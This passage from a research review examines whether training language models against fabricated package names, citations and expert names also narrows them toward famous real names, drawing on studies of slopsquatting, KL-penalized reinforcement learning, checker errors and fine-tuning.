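Some researchers see the loss of obscure real names as an improvement in software, whereas both views so far treat it as a drawback. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues call a model conservative if it names few distinct packages, generally the most popular ones, and verbose if it names many. The more conservative models in their tests invented fewer names, so the researchers recommend a short list of well-known packages. Those models also scored highest on a test of code quality, and the researchers therefore suggest that developers may not have to sacrifice quality to reduce inventions. On this view, the narrowed model in the earlier example, with 92 famous names and 8 obscure ones, is better than the filtered model with 75 and 25.

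The Open Source Security Foundation offers developers similar advice in its sample instructions for coding assistants (OpenSSF, 2025). The instructions recommend popular libraries that the community trusts, and advise against adding an obscure one if the standard library or a well-known package can do the same job. This leaves room for an obscure package when no well-known one will do.

### Why a registry lookup isn't enough

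A simpler policy would let the model name anything, then delete any name the registry doesn't list. Spracklen and colleagues reject this because a lookup also accepts any invented name that an attacker has since registered.

An attacker would find it harder to get a package onto a list of known good packages chosen by popularity. Spracklen and colleagues consider such a list more effective than a lookup, but also blunt, and someone has to keep verifying and updating it. Joseph Spracklen, in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM), proposes combining curated lists with retrieval and with fine-tuning on known good packages. A shorter list narrows the model's choices more. The 20,000 most popular Python packages, which the researchers used in their retrieval test, are only about 3% of PyPI.

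OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that each organization keep its own list of approved packages. It also advises being suspicious of packages that have very few downloads, are less than 30 days old, or come from a lone maintainer with no other packages. Many legitimate but little-used packages would look suspicious by these standards. However, the automatic block that OWASP recommends depends only on age, so it would stop a package that an attacker registered last week but allow an obscure, years-old one.

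### Registrations and malware

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to coding questions from five recent models. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once.

About six months later, Churilov checked the 2,282 distinct invented names against the live registries and found that 25 of them, or 1.1%, had been registered. At least one had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them.

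The list of names that all five models invented had accidentally been public for most of that time, so Churilov could test whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no detectable effect. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. In the main comparison, which matched names by length and by how often they appeared, the counts were 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. With groups this small, the comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

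Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began. The registries had since removed the malware, but while it was online, a lookup would have accepted all of these names.

These figures give a rough idea of when caution is worthwhile. In the earlier expected-score formula, λ is the harm from naming a package that doesn't exist, expressed as a multiple of the ideal package's value. Suppose that installing malware does harm equal to 1,000 times that value, and ignore the time developers waste on names nobody has registered. If only the one confirmed case was malicious, an invented name has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of causing that harm, so λ is about 0.44. A model that is 70% sure of an ideal obscure package and 98% sure of a famous one should then choose the famous one if it is at least 0.59 times as valuable. If all 25 registrations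 were malicious, λ would be about 11, and naming nothing would be better than naming the obscure package.

An assistant avoids most of this risk if it can confirm that an obscure package has existed for years. The registration data are therefore a stronger reason to avoid unverified names than to avoid obscure ones.

### Maintenance, documentation and code quality

Famous packages may also be better maintained. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) collected security scores for 146,951 npm packages that at least one other package used, and 86.7% scored 0 out of 10 for maintenance. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a similar figure for PyPI, 75.9%. The score reflects activity such as code changes and responses to reported issues, so a small package that needs no changes may also get a 0.

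Models already tend to choose established packages. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave 112 Python questions to six models from 2024. The median third-party library in the answers had about 7,000 GitHub stars and was nearly eight years old. The researchers consider this a benefit for software that has to be stable. But popular packages can stop being maintained. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) classed 38% of a large sample of popular npm packages as inactive.

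The evidence on documentation is indirect. For *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab asked 118 JavaScript developers to rate 17 factors in choosing a package. Documentation rated highest, averaging 4.64 out of 5, ahead of downloads and stars. Among the 2,527 packages they compared, the widely used ones tended to have longer introductory files, though length is only a crude sign of good documentation. Someone choosing a package benefits from good documentation whether it attracted the users or the users improved it.

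Models also write better code with popular tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% on the first attempt in Python, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Most of its failed programs in Erlang and Racket didn't compile. The researchers also had coding assistants build whole applications with different combinations of languages and frameworks. Mainstream combinations typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones often needed five to ten.

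Newer models may have a smaller gap. Languages and frameworks are also much larger than most packages, and a model might learn a small package's few functions from its documentation during the task. The most cautious choice may be to use no outside package. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a finding that models do better on tasks that need only Python's standard library.

### What popularity doesn't measure

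One objection is that popularity is a poor guide to safety. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found almost no relationship between how many projects use an npm package and how quickly its maintainers release a security fix after writing it (correlation −0.08).

Counts of known vulnerabilities don't show whether popular packages are safer, because people examine popular packages more closely. *DCI* (2026) describes a study in which projects with better security scores had more known vulnerabilities, and the explanation given was that these projects were more popular and drew more scrutiny. An obscure package may have no known vulnerabilities because no one has looked for them. Zahan and Williams found fewer vulnerabilities in packages with better scores, using a larger sample and accounting for factors such as downloads and age. This suggests judging a package by its security practices as well as its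 popularity.

People can also fake popularity. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) notes that attackers use fake stars to promote malware. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) found no clear effect of such signals on downloads, but warns that coding agents, which install packages with little human oversight, could make faked popularity more effective. Models learn which packages are famous largely from their training text, so fake stars are probably more dangerous when an assistant looks up current ratings.

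### When everyone gets the same default

Another objection is that a flaw in a shared default affects everyone who relies on it. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with package versions by giving ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asking them to state a version for each outside package. The models named at least one version with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model.

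In this case the most familiar choice was often an unsafe one, and the models often chose the same vulnerable versions. At least nine of the ten models used each of the five most common ones, and the top ten accounted for 26% of all vulnerable choices. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models favor older versions because those appear more often in training text.

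Supporters of well-known defaults can reply that more people look for flaws in a popular package, and that one fix protects all its users. But the fix helps only if the model names the new version. Wang and colleagues found that asking models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced unsafe choices. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that checks the registry and blocks outdated versions. It brought coding agents to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with one model and 52 of 54 with another. Developers can therefore correct outdated versions without changing which packages a model prefers.

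Choosing an obscure package doesn't necessarily avoid shared failures either, because it may itself depend on popular packages. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) reports that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 packages and 39 maintainers.

### New projects and unusual requests

Well-known defaults also make it harder for new packages to find their first users. A minimum-age rule might make a new package wait a month, but a popularity rule requires it to become popular some other way first, which gets harder as more developers choose packages through assistants. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across hundreds of tasks.

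A developer with a deadline has no duty to test new software, and can still ask for lesser-known options. But even if the well-known default is a reasonable choice for each developer, better new packages may go unnoticed when everyone chooses it, leaving all developers worse off.

The right default also depends on the request. A beginner who needs to store passwords should probably get a famous, heavily tested library. The developer who wanted ECMWF weather data gains little from cffi, even if it is well maintained. Gu and colleagues found that models favored Python and JavaScript even for systems that handle many simultaneous users, for which the researchers considered Go or Rust a better fit. OpenSSF's advice would not justify a famous default in such cases, because it applies only when the well-known package can do the same job.

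### Citations and experts

The security argument applies only to software. An invented paper or expert doesn't by itself let an attacker take over a reader's computer or steal passwords. Fabricated citations still do harm, but replacing them with famous ones doesn't necessarily reduce that harm.

A famous package that loosely fits a request can often do the job with some extra work, but a famous paper that doesn't support the claim is a wrong citation. It may be harder to catch than an invented one, because a search for an invented paper should find nothing, while the famous paper exists and the reader has to open it to discover the problem. A patient looking for a nearby specialist in a rare disease also gets little help from the name of the field's best-known professor.

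Most of the practical advantages of famous packages don't apply to famous papers. A paper doesn't need security updates, and a model doesn't have to write working code with it. Heavily cited papers have usually been scrutinized more, though, and the famous answer is sometimes right, as when someone asks which paper introduced a well-known method. When a model knows only a famous name that doesn't fit the question, abstaining is usually safer.

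## Whether training keeps the balance between famous and obscure real names

The first two views disagree about whether a fabrication penalty changes the ratio of famous to obscure real names. In ideal training it doesn't, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every real name by the same factor. Actual training uses a limited number of sampled answers, many small updates, and a checker that makes mistakes, and any of these can shift the ratio toward famous names.

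*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a loss of variety from the removal of wrong answers by taking only the correct answers and calculating their effective number, which is the exponential of their entropy. Ten equally likely answers have an effective number of 10, and the number approaches 1 as probability concentrates on a single answer. If a request has two real names as correct answers, the effective number is about 1.75 when the model splits its correct answers 75 to 25 between them, and 1.32 when the split is 92 to 8. Moving probability from fabricated names to real ones doesn't change the number as long as the real names keep their proportions.

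### Names that training never samples

A checker can reward a name only if the model produces it. When a model answers a prompt eight times, a name with a 50% probability in each answer appears at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a name with a 1% probability.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that rewarding correct answers favors the common ones. In their simplified version of training, the original model samples a set of answers. Each correct answer in the sample gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0, including correct answers that weren't sampled. Training finds the best distribution for these rewards under a KL penalty. Of two correct answers, the one the original model gives more often is at least as likely to gain probability. The researchers call this selection bias.

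Training in effect treats a missed real name as a fabricated one. With β = 0.5, the odds of a missed name relative to a famous name that did appear fall to about 14% of their earlier level. With β = 0.1, they fall by a factor of about 22,000.

Suppose a model answers a request with one famous name 60% of the time, each of twenty obscure real names 1% of the time, and fabricated names the rest of the time. If β is very small and the sample contains eight answers, only one or two of the obscure names are likely to appear, and the obscure names' share of real answers falls from 25% to about 2.5%. With a sample of 100, it falls to about 17%, and with larger samples it approaches 25%.

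These figures assume a single sample. Training draws new samples throughout, so a missed name can still appear later, but this becomes less likely as other names gain probability. Once a name's probability has dropped from 1% to 0.2%, it appears in only 1.6% of groups of eight.

Fine-tuning on checked outputs has a milder version of the problem. Each copy of a real name in the sample counts once, so the tail share stays at 25% on average. But a sample of 100 answers would miss about 7 of the 20 obscure names, and the other 13 would take over their share. Losing those names also counts as narrowing.

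Gai and colleagues prove a second result, which they call reinforcement bias. If every correct answer appears in the sample, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. The filtered model does the same, so the ratio between real names stays the same. They describe both biases as causes of collapse, but their measure of diversity depends only on the proportions among correct answers, so reinforcement bias alone doesn't change it. In their model, narrowing comes entirely from the correct answers that the sample missed.

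### How small updates favor the leading name

Even perfect sampling might not preserve the balance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model with one adjustable score for each possible answer, where a higher score means a higher probability. Training raises the average reward in very small steps. At each step, an answer's score changes at this rate:

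probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a request has three possible answers: a famous name (60% probability), an obscure real name (20%) and a fabricated name (20%). If a real name earns a reward of 1 and a fabricated name earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, and both real names are 0.2 above it. The famous name's score then rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the obscure name's at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The famous name's score rises faster because the model produces that name more often, and the increase makes the model produce it even more often.

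The table follows this equation forward until various amounts of fabrication remain.

| Fabricated share | Tail share in ideal training | Tail share under these updates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before training) | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 1% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 3% |

This result differs from the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues because the updates differ. In their theorem, each round multiplies the probabilities of all real names by the same factor. Here, each step adds more to the score of a frequent name than to that of a rare one. A real language model matches neither description exactly, because its names share parameters, so changing the probability of one name also changes others.

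The effect is much larger when there are many real answers and each is rare. Consider a niche request with one famous answer at 10%, thirty obscure real names at 1% each and sixty fabricated names at 1% each. The filtered model would have a tail share of 75%. Under the small updates, the tail share falls to about 15% by the time fabricated answers are down to 20%, and to about 3% by the time they are down to 5%. This happens because promoting the one real name that comes up often is the quickest way to raise the average reward.

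Most of the training signal also comes from niche requests. If all eight answers in a group are real names, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. When 4% of a model's names are fabricated, which is within the range Churilov measured in recent models, about 72% of groups of eight contain only real names. For the niche request, where 60% are fabricated, about 98% of groups contain both real and fabricated names. Any drift toward famous names would therefore be strongest on niche requests, where obscure names matter most.

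Sinha and colleagues tested their argument in a simple grid with two destinations that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. With standard training, the model reached both early on but ended up going to the one with 35 routes almost every time.

They also trained a language model on puzzles with several valid answers, all of which they could list. After standard training with a KL penalty, the model's samples covered 16.0% of the valid answers to puzzles about cause and effect, 31.6% for three-dimensional structures and 9.5% for logical rules about genes. Changing the reward to favor rarer answers raised these figures to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%, so the model could produce many of the answers it had left out. Both sets of figures come from trained models, so they don't show how much variety the original model had.

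### How much a KL penalty protects

According to Sinha and colleagues, the drift occurs regardless of the KL penalty, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding a KL penalty changes the objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the best distribution gives some probability to every answer the original model could produce. Collapse is therefore avoidable in principle, provided that the model can represent this distribution and training can reach it.

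Dymetman argues that a language model often can't represent this balance without also inventing names. Suppose the only real packages for a request are rain-map and wind-plot, and a very limited model chooses the second half of a name without regard to the first. If it names both packages equally often, half of its answers will be the invented names rain-plot and wind-map. It can avoid inventing names only by always giving the same package.

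Dymetman's experiment is similar. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. But the model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't reliably match the last digit to the first.

At β = 0.5, the trained model's answers were still spread across about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, 97% of its answers were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000 alone. About half of the filtered model's answers would have been among the six valid sequences that the trained model dropped.

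The limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered one, but only by making more errors. The version that best covered the valid sequences, by one standard measure, produced a valid sequence only about 39% of the time. A low β gives validity so much weight that training increases it almost regardless of how much variety is lost. Large language models are far less limited than this model, since they can use everything they have written so far. Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

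The same tradeoff can be calculated for names. In the 60/20/20 example, a narrowed model with 92 famous names and 8 obscure ones has a KL divergence from the original that is about 0.10 higher than the filtered model's. Yang and colleagues, who improved factual recall with reinforcement learning, used β = 0.001. At that setting, the narrowing lowers the reward by 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 points, which preventing one fabricated name in 10,000 answers would offset. Narrowing can therefore raise the reward of a model that still makes a few errors on unfamiliar names, but not that of a perfect filtered model, which has no fabrications left to prevent.

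Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly, and the model still collapsed at small values of β. The paper attributes this to the steep push toward valid answers early in training.

A stronger KL penalty also has drawbacks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. At that value, the narrowing in the example would have to prevent about 40 fabricated names in 10,000 to be worthwhile. Many developers have instead moved away from a strong penalty. *SAGE* (2026) lists several training methods that remove it, and others that weaken it gradually or replace it.

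### When a penalty on one name affects another

Lowering the probability of a fabricated name may also lower the probability of real names that resemble it. The calculations with separate scores leave out this possible cause of narrowing.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe how to measure this. For each answer, they calculate the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. If these changes point in similar directions for two answers, rewarding one makes both more likely, and penalizing one makes both less likely. If they point in opposite directions, penalizing one answer makes the other more likely.

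The researchers measured this on correct solutions to math problems. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had a strong positive link, while pairs that used different methods had a weak or negative one. An obscure weather package and an invented one might also have a positive link, because both are unfamiliar and their names have similar parts. Penalizing the invented name would then teach the model to avoid unfamiliar names in general, as the first view predicts. If the link is close to zero, the penalty would remove only the invented name. The experiment included no package names, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

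Huang, Xu and Li also prove, under certain assumptions, that common forms of reinforcement learning lead a model to concentrate on a single way of solving each problem. In their experiments with two model families, accuracy improved at first and then dropped abruptly with five training methods, including two that penalized the model for moving away from its original distribution.

### What carries over from reasoning tasks

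None of these experiments asked a model to name packages, papers or people, so they are indirect evidence about names. Gai and colleagues used math problems and Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Sinha and colleagues used grids, logic puzzles and molecule design, while Huang, Xu and Li used math, science and coding tests.

The sampling arithmetic applies to any kind of answer, but losing an obscure package name may matter more than losing one way of solving an equation. A model can usually solve the equation another way, but it may have no good substitute for the package. On the other hand, a package name is short and appears in the same form each time, so training can reward it repeatedly, while a long mathematical argument almost never recurs word for word.

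The number of correct answers also matters. Gai and colleagues found that rewarding less likely answers improved results on Countdown, where problems tend to have many solutions, and worsened them on a set of math problems with fewer solutions. A request for useful plotting packages is more like Countdown because many answers are right. A request for the paper that introduced a particular method has only one right answer, so there is no balance between famous and obscure names for training to change.

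### When the checker is wrong about obscure names

So far the checker has been perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts a famous real name 99% of the time and an obscure real name only 80% of the time, with each check an independent draw. Famous names then earn an average reward of 0.99, and obscure ones 0.80. The best policy multiplies each name's original probability by exp(average reward/β), so the odds of an obscure name against a famous one change by a factor of

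exp((0.80 − 0.99)/β)

At β = 0.1 this is exp(−1.9), or about 0.15. The table shows the effect on a request whose original tail share was 25%.

| β | Odds of an obscure name, compared with before training | Tail share among real names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Lowering β removes more fabricated names, but with this checker it also removes obscure real ones. A perfect checker would leave the balance between famous and obscure names unchanged, so the shift comes from the checker's errors, not from sampling error or a limitation of the model. The obscure names never quite reach zero, as the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees, but at 0.3% few users would ever see one. Huang, Xu and Li prove more generally that if one option's average reward exceeds the others' by enough, relative to β, nearly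 all of the probability goes to that option even with a KL penalty.

The outcome is different if the checker makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose it always rejects certain obscure names, which make up a fifth of the obscure names the model gives, and always accepts the rest. As β approaches zero, the tail share falls only to about 21%. The rejected names almost disappear, but the accepted ones keep their frequency relative to famous names. A registry lookup is usually consistent in this way. A language model used as the checker may give different verdicts on the same name, which brings it closer to the case in the table.

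Accepting fabricated names affects the balance less than rejecting real ones. It leaves more fabricated names in the model's answers, but doesn't by itself change the ratio of famous to obscure real names.

### Mistakes in actual checkers

Churilov's study of five recent models shows how easily a registry check can go wrong. Earlier versions compared the names that models gave with package lists from 2025. The latest version checked the live registries, using two lookup methods per registry. It counted a name as absent only if neither method found it in either of two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. These checks and better rules for extracting names lowered every model's fabrication rate by about a fifth.

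Churilov cut Claude Haiku 4.5's count of supposed fabrications from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, which in Python can differ from the names used to install packages. Another 51 were names of packages that already existed when the model named them. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

Churilov had also listed 121 Python names that all five models seemed to invent, but 26 of them turned out to be correct import names. If a developer had used the old check in training, it would have penalized models for writing correct code.

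These errors may not favor famous packages. Names that five different models all produce probably belong to widely used software, so the old check may have penalized some famous packages too. The improved check more clearly favors them, because it is more reliable for common packages than for rare ones, as in the 99% and 80% example. Churilov recognized import names with a table of about 1,157 common ones. Rarer import names still count as fabrications, and these are mostly names that few of the models produce.

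Outdated lists probably have a similar bias. Among the names Churilov checked against the live registries, 84 Python and 77 JavaScript packages had existed before the models named them. Some were missing from the old lists because they were too new, and a new package has had little time to become popular. A developer who trains a model with a saved copy of a registry would run the same risk if the model had read about packages released after the copy was made.

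Citation checkers are likely to mistake real papers for invented ones more often when the papers are obscure. The databases that Naboulsi searched didn't cover every real work, and the gaps would tend to affect obscure papers because heavily cited ones usually appear in several databases. Naboulsi didn't report separate error rates for famous and obscure papers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

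### Whether models can recognize real names

A developer could use a language model as the checker, or rely on the trained model's own ability to tell which names are real. That ability matters for the first view in either case. In the earlier expected-score example, an obscure package remained the best answer under a penalty only if the model put the probability that it existed above about 83%.

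Spracklen and colleagues gave four models from 2024 or earlier a mixture of real and fabricated names from models' answers and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75% of the time, including on names they had produced themselves. CodeLlama called most names valid, whether or not they were.

The researchers then had models check their own answers. If a model classified one of its packages as invalid, it answered again without that package, up to five times. This lowered DeepSeek's fabrication rate from 16.14% to 13.04%, but CodeLlama's only from 26.28% to 25.51%. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also reject a real package.

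They didn't report accuracy by popularity, and an overall figure can hide a large gap. A model that correctly recognizes 90% of the real names in a test, four-fifths of them famous, might recognize 97% of the famous names and only 62% of the obscure ones. If it served as the checker with β = 0.1 and its errors varied from one check to the next, the odds of the trained model producing an obscure name rather than a famous one would fall to about 3% of their earlier level. Newer models are probably better at recognizing real names, but the gap between famous and obscure names matters more than average accuracy.

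### Confident errors after later training

Training after pretraining can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to what it knows. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five original models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as confident if the model gave the words of a wrong answer an average probability of at least 95%. The original models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the finished versions each made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

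Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The original models were usually unsure about these subjects, but the finished versions often gave a wrong answer with near certainty. When the researchers asked for ten new answers to each of these questions, the models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases.

Confident errors increased at each training stage in a series of public models based on Llama-3.1-8B, from 63 in the original model to 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model's choice of first word also became steadily more concentrated over these stages.

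This gives some support to the first view. Later training narrowed the range of the models' answers about obscure subjects, where it matters most that the correct answer remains among them. In a sample of confident errors by the finished Mistral-7B, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 6th among the model's options in a test of common facts, but 42nd in PopQA. An answer ranked that low would rarely appear in a group of eight, so a checker could seldom reward it.

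The models still had some ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, though. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Mistral-7B's internal activity during confident answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier picked the correct one about 80% of the time, and this rate barely changed after ten rounds of preference training.

The study doesn't show that fabrication penalties make models prefer famous names. None of the training it examined was designed to penalize fabricated names, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether accuracy rose or fell. The popularity figures also measure how well known the subject of each question is, not the answer. A question about an obscure film can have a famous director as its answer, and a wrong answer can be famous or obscure.

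Two of the errors the paper quotes involve famous people. One model answered that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, and another answer credited Ian Fleming with *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, a novel by John le Carré. A checker that tests only whether a name is real would have rewarded both answers.

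## Evidence from software packages

Narrowing should be easier to detect in software packages than in any other domain, because a registry lookup shows whether a package exists and download counts show how popular it is. Researchers have trained models against fabricated package names in several experiments, but they didn't report the popularity or variety of the real names the trained models gave, so the evidence on narrowing is indirect.

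### Which libraries models choose

Models prefer well-known libraries even in studies with no fabrication penalty. For *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered 525 Python tasks three times. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with reference solutions, and their descriptions didn't name the outside libraries those solutions used. The prompt required the model to use at least one outside library.

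The models overused NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. The reference solutions used it on 220 tasks, and seven of the eight models used it on more, up to 371. Of the tasks on which a model imported NumPy, 35% to 45% had a reference solution that didn't use it, depending on the model. Some of this use may have been reasonable, since a task can have several good solutions and the prompt required an outside library. But the models didn't overuse every library. The reference solutions used SciPy, a more specialized scientific library, on 62 tasks, and seven of the eight models used it on fewer, in one case only 29.

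The models each used between 32 and 39 different libraries, and the reference solutions used 34. More than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads, but the tasks call for only a small set, so these counts don't measure how many libraries a model would name across more varied requests.

Twist and colleagues also asked each model for starting code for five projects, 100 times per project. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer rival whose popularity was growing faster. Because all the libraries in these comparisons are famous, the results show that models prefer older famous libraries to newer ones, but not how they treat little-known libraries.

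Models from different developers choose similarly popular libraries. Across the six models in Latendresse and colleagues' study, the median number of forks for the chosen libraries ranged from 1,292 to 1,682. Forks are copies of a library's code made by other programmers.

Models can also list more libraries than they use. Twist and colleagues prompted each model to rank the best libraries for each project, then compared the ranking with the model's code. For the web server, Qwen-2.5-Coder's top five were Flask, Django REST framework, FastAPI, Tornado and Bottle, but all of its code used Flask. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked FastAPI first but used Flask three times as often as FastAPI.

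The two rankings correlated at a statistically significant level in only 9 of 40 comparisons. That count overstates the mismatch because the test compares whole rankings. For the database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their answers, yet none of the correlations for that project was significant.

The mismatch was clearer for programming languages. Six of the eight models ranked C++ first for a fast trading platform but then wrote Python more often than any other language. The researchers later told two models to think about the choice of language, or to rank the options, before writing code. In 23 of 30 cases, the model then most often chose the language it had originally ranked first. A narrow range of names in a model's code therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the others.

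Coding agents, which work inside existing projects, may choose more varied libraries. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found that 29.5% imported a library. Twist and colleagues cite this study as early evidence of more diverse library use. Some of that variety may come from the projects, since an agent can see which libraries people have already chosen.

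None of these studies isolates the effect of a fabrication penalty. They tested finished models, whose later training may have included one, and didn't compare them with earlier versions of the same models.

### Why comparing models isn't enough

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues based their advice to keep to well-known packages on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The models that named fewer distinct packages tended to fabricate less. This correlation seems to suggest that a model must give up breadth to become more accurate.

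Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because fabricated names count toward the number of distinct names a model recommends. Suppose two models name the same 1,000 real packages, but one also invents 500. That model has a higher fabrication rate and recommends 1,500 distinct names instead of 1,000.

The models also differed in size, training data and developer. The GPT models fabricated 5.2% of their package names on average, compared with 21.7% for the open models. A model with better training data might invent fewer names because it has learned more real ones, and prefer popular packages for some other reason. Even if penalties caused the difference, the correlation wouldn't show whether they had removed obscure real names or only fabricated ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training, counting only its real names.

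Giving fewer names isn't enough to prevent fabrication. In the Python tests, Mistral 7B gave about 38,000 names, half as many as GPT-4 Turbo, but it fabricated 20.7% of them, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. Across all 16 models, the correlation between the total number of names and the fabrication rate is only about 0.1, based on the published counts.

Changing the settings of a single model avoids some of these problems. Spracklen and colleagues varied temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. In the four models they tested, fabrication increased with temperature, and at the highest settings the open models gave more fabricated names than real ones. But fabrication also rose slightly when the researchers blocked unlikely words altogether.

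The researchers point out that many fabricated names persist because they are among the model's most likely answers. Keeping to likely names therefore doesn't make a model accurate. A penalty has to make those fabricated names less likely, which doesn't necessarily require the model to give up real names that are unlikely.

### Fine-tuning on real names

Spracklen and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning them on answers without the fabricated packages. HumanEval, the coding test in this table, checks whether short programs work.

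| Model | Fabricated names before | Fabricated names after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

DeepSeek's coding score fell by half, possibly because the answers in its training examples were lists of packages instead of programs. Training therefore changed much more than the package names it invents. If DeepSeek also began to choose different real packages, this general damage could be the cause.

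Most of the training data must also have come from other models, because each model produced at most about 77,000 lists of packages in the main experiment, while the training set contained 560,000 samples. Fine-tuning could therefore have moved each model's preferences toward those of the whole group. This might narrow them, because packages that many models name appear most often in the data, or broaden them, because the data could include obscure packages that the model had never named. The researchers didn't report the variety or popularity of packages after fine-tuning, so the direction is unknown.

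Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models in a similar way on a smaller scale and checked whether the models still named real packages. They trained each model on sets of 50 requests for package recommendations, choosing requests on which it often fabricated names, and then asked it for installation commands on other requests. The table compares fine-tuning with their own model-editing method, which rewards real names, penalizes fabricated ones and limits other changes.

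| Model and measure | Before training | After fine-tuning | After model editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder: fabricated share of names | 29.9% | 25.5% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder: answers with a real package | 63.2% | 62.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3: fabricated share of names | 35.7% | 0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3: answers with a real package | 60.4% | 0.05% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1: fabricated share of names | 34.5% | 0% | 24.9% |
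| Llama-3.1: answers with a real package | 66.0% | 0% | 76.8% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 invented no packages in their installation commands because they had almost completely stopped naming packages. On new requests for recommendations, which had the same form as the training examples, the share of answers with a real package fell only from 79.9% to 64.2% in Qwen3 and rose slightly in Llama-3.1. How training affects real names can therefore depend on how a user asks for them.

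A model-editing study by Liu and colleagues provides some evidence that penalizing fabricated names doesn't have to suppress real ones. They tested the model on 100 new requests for package recommendations. After the full training, 82% of answers contained a real package, and 15% of the names were fabricated. When they left out the penalty on fabricated names and kept the other two parts of the training, those figures were 45% and 56%.

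But this measure counts an answer as a success if it includes at least one real package, even one that doesn't fit the request. A model that recommended only NumPy for every request would score 100% and fabricate no names.

### Training a model on its own package names

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues introduced Adaptive Unlearning, which uses only the model's own outputs and so avoids mixing in other models' preferences. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has three parts.

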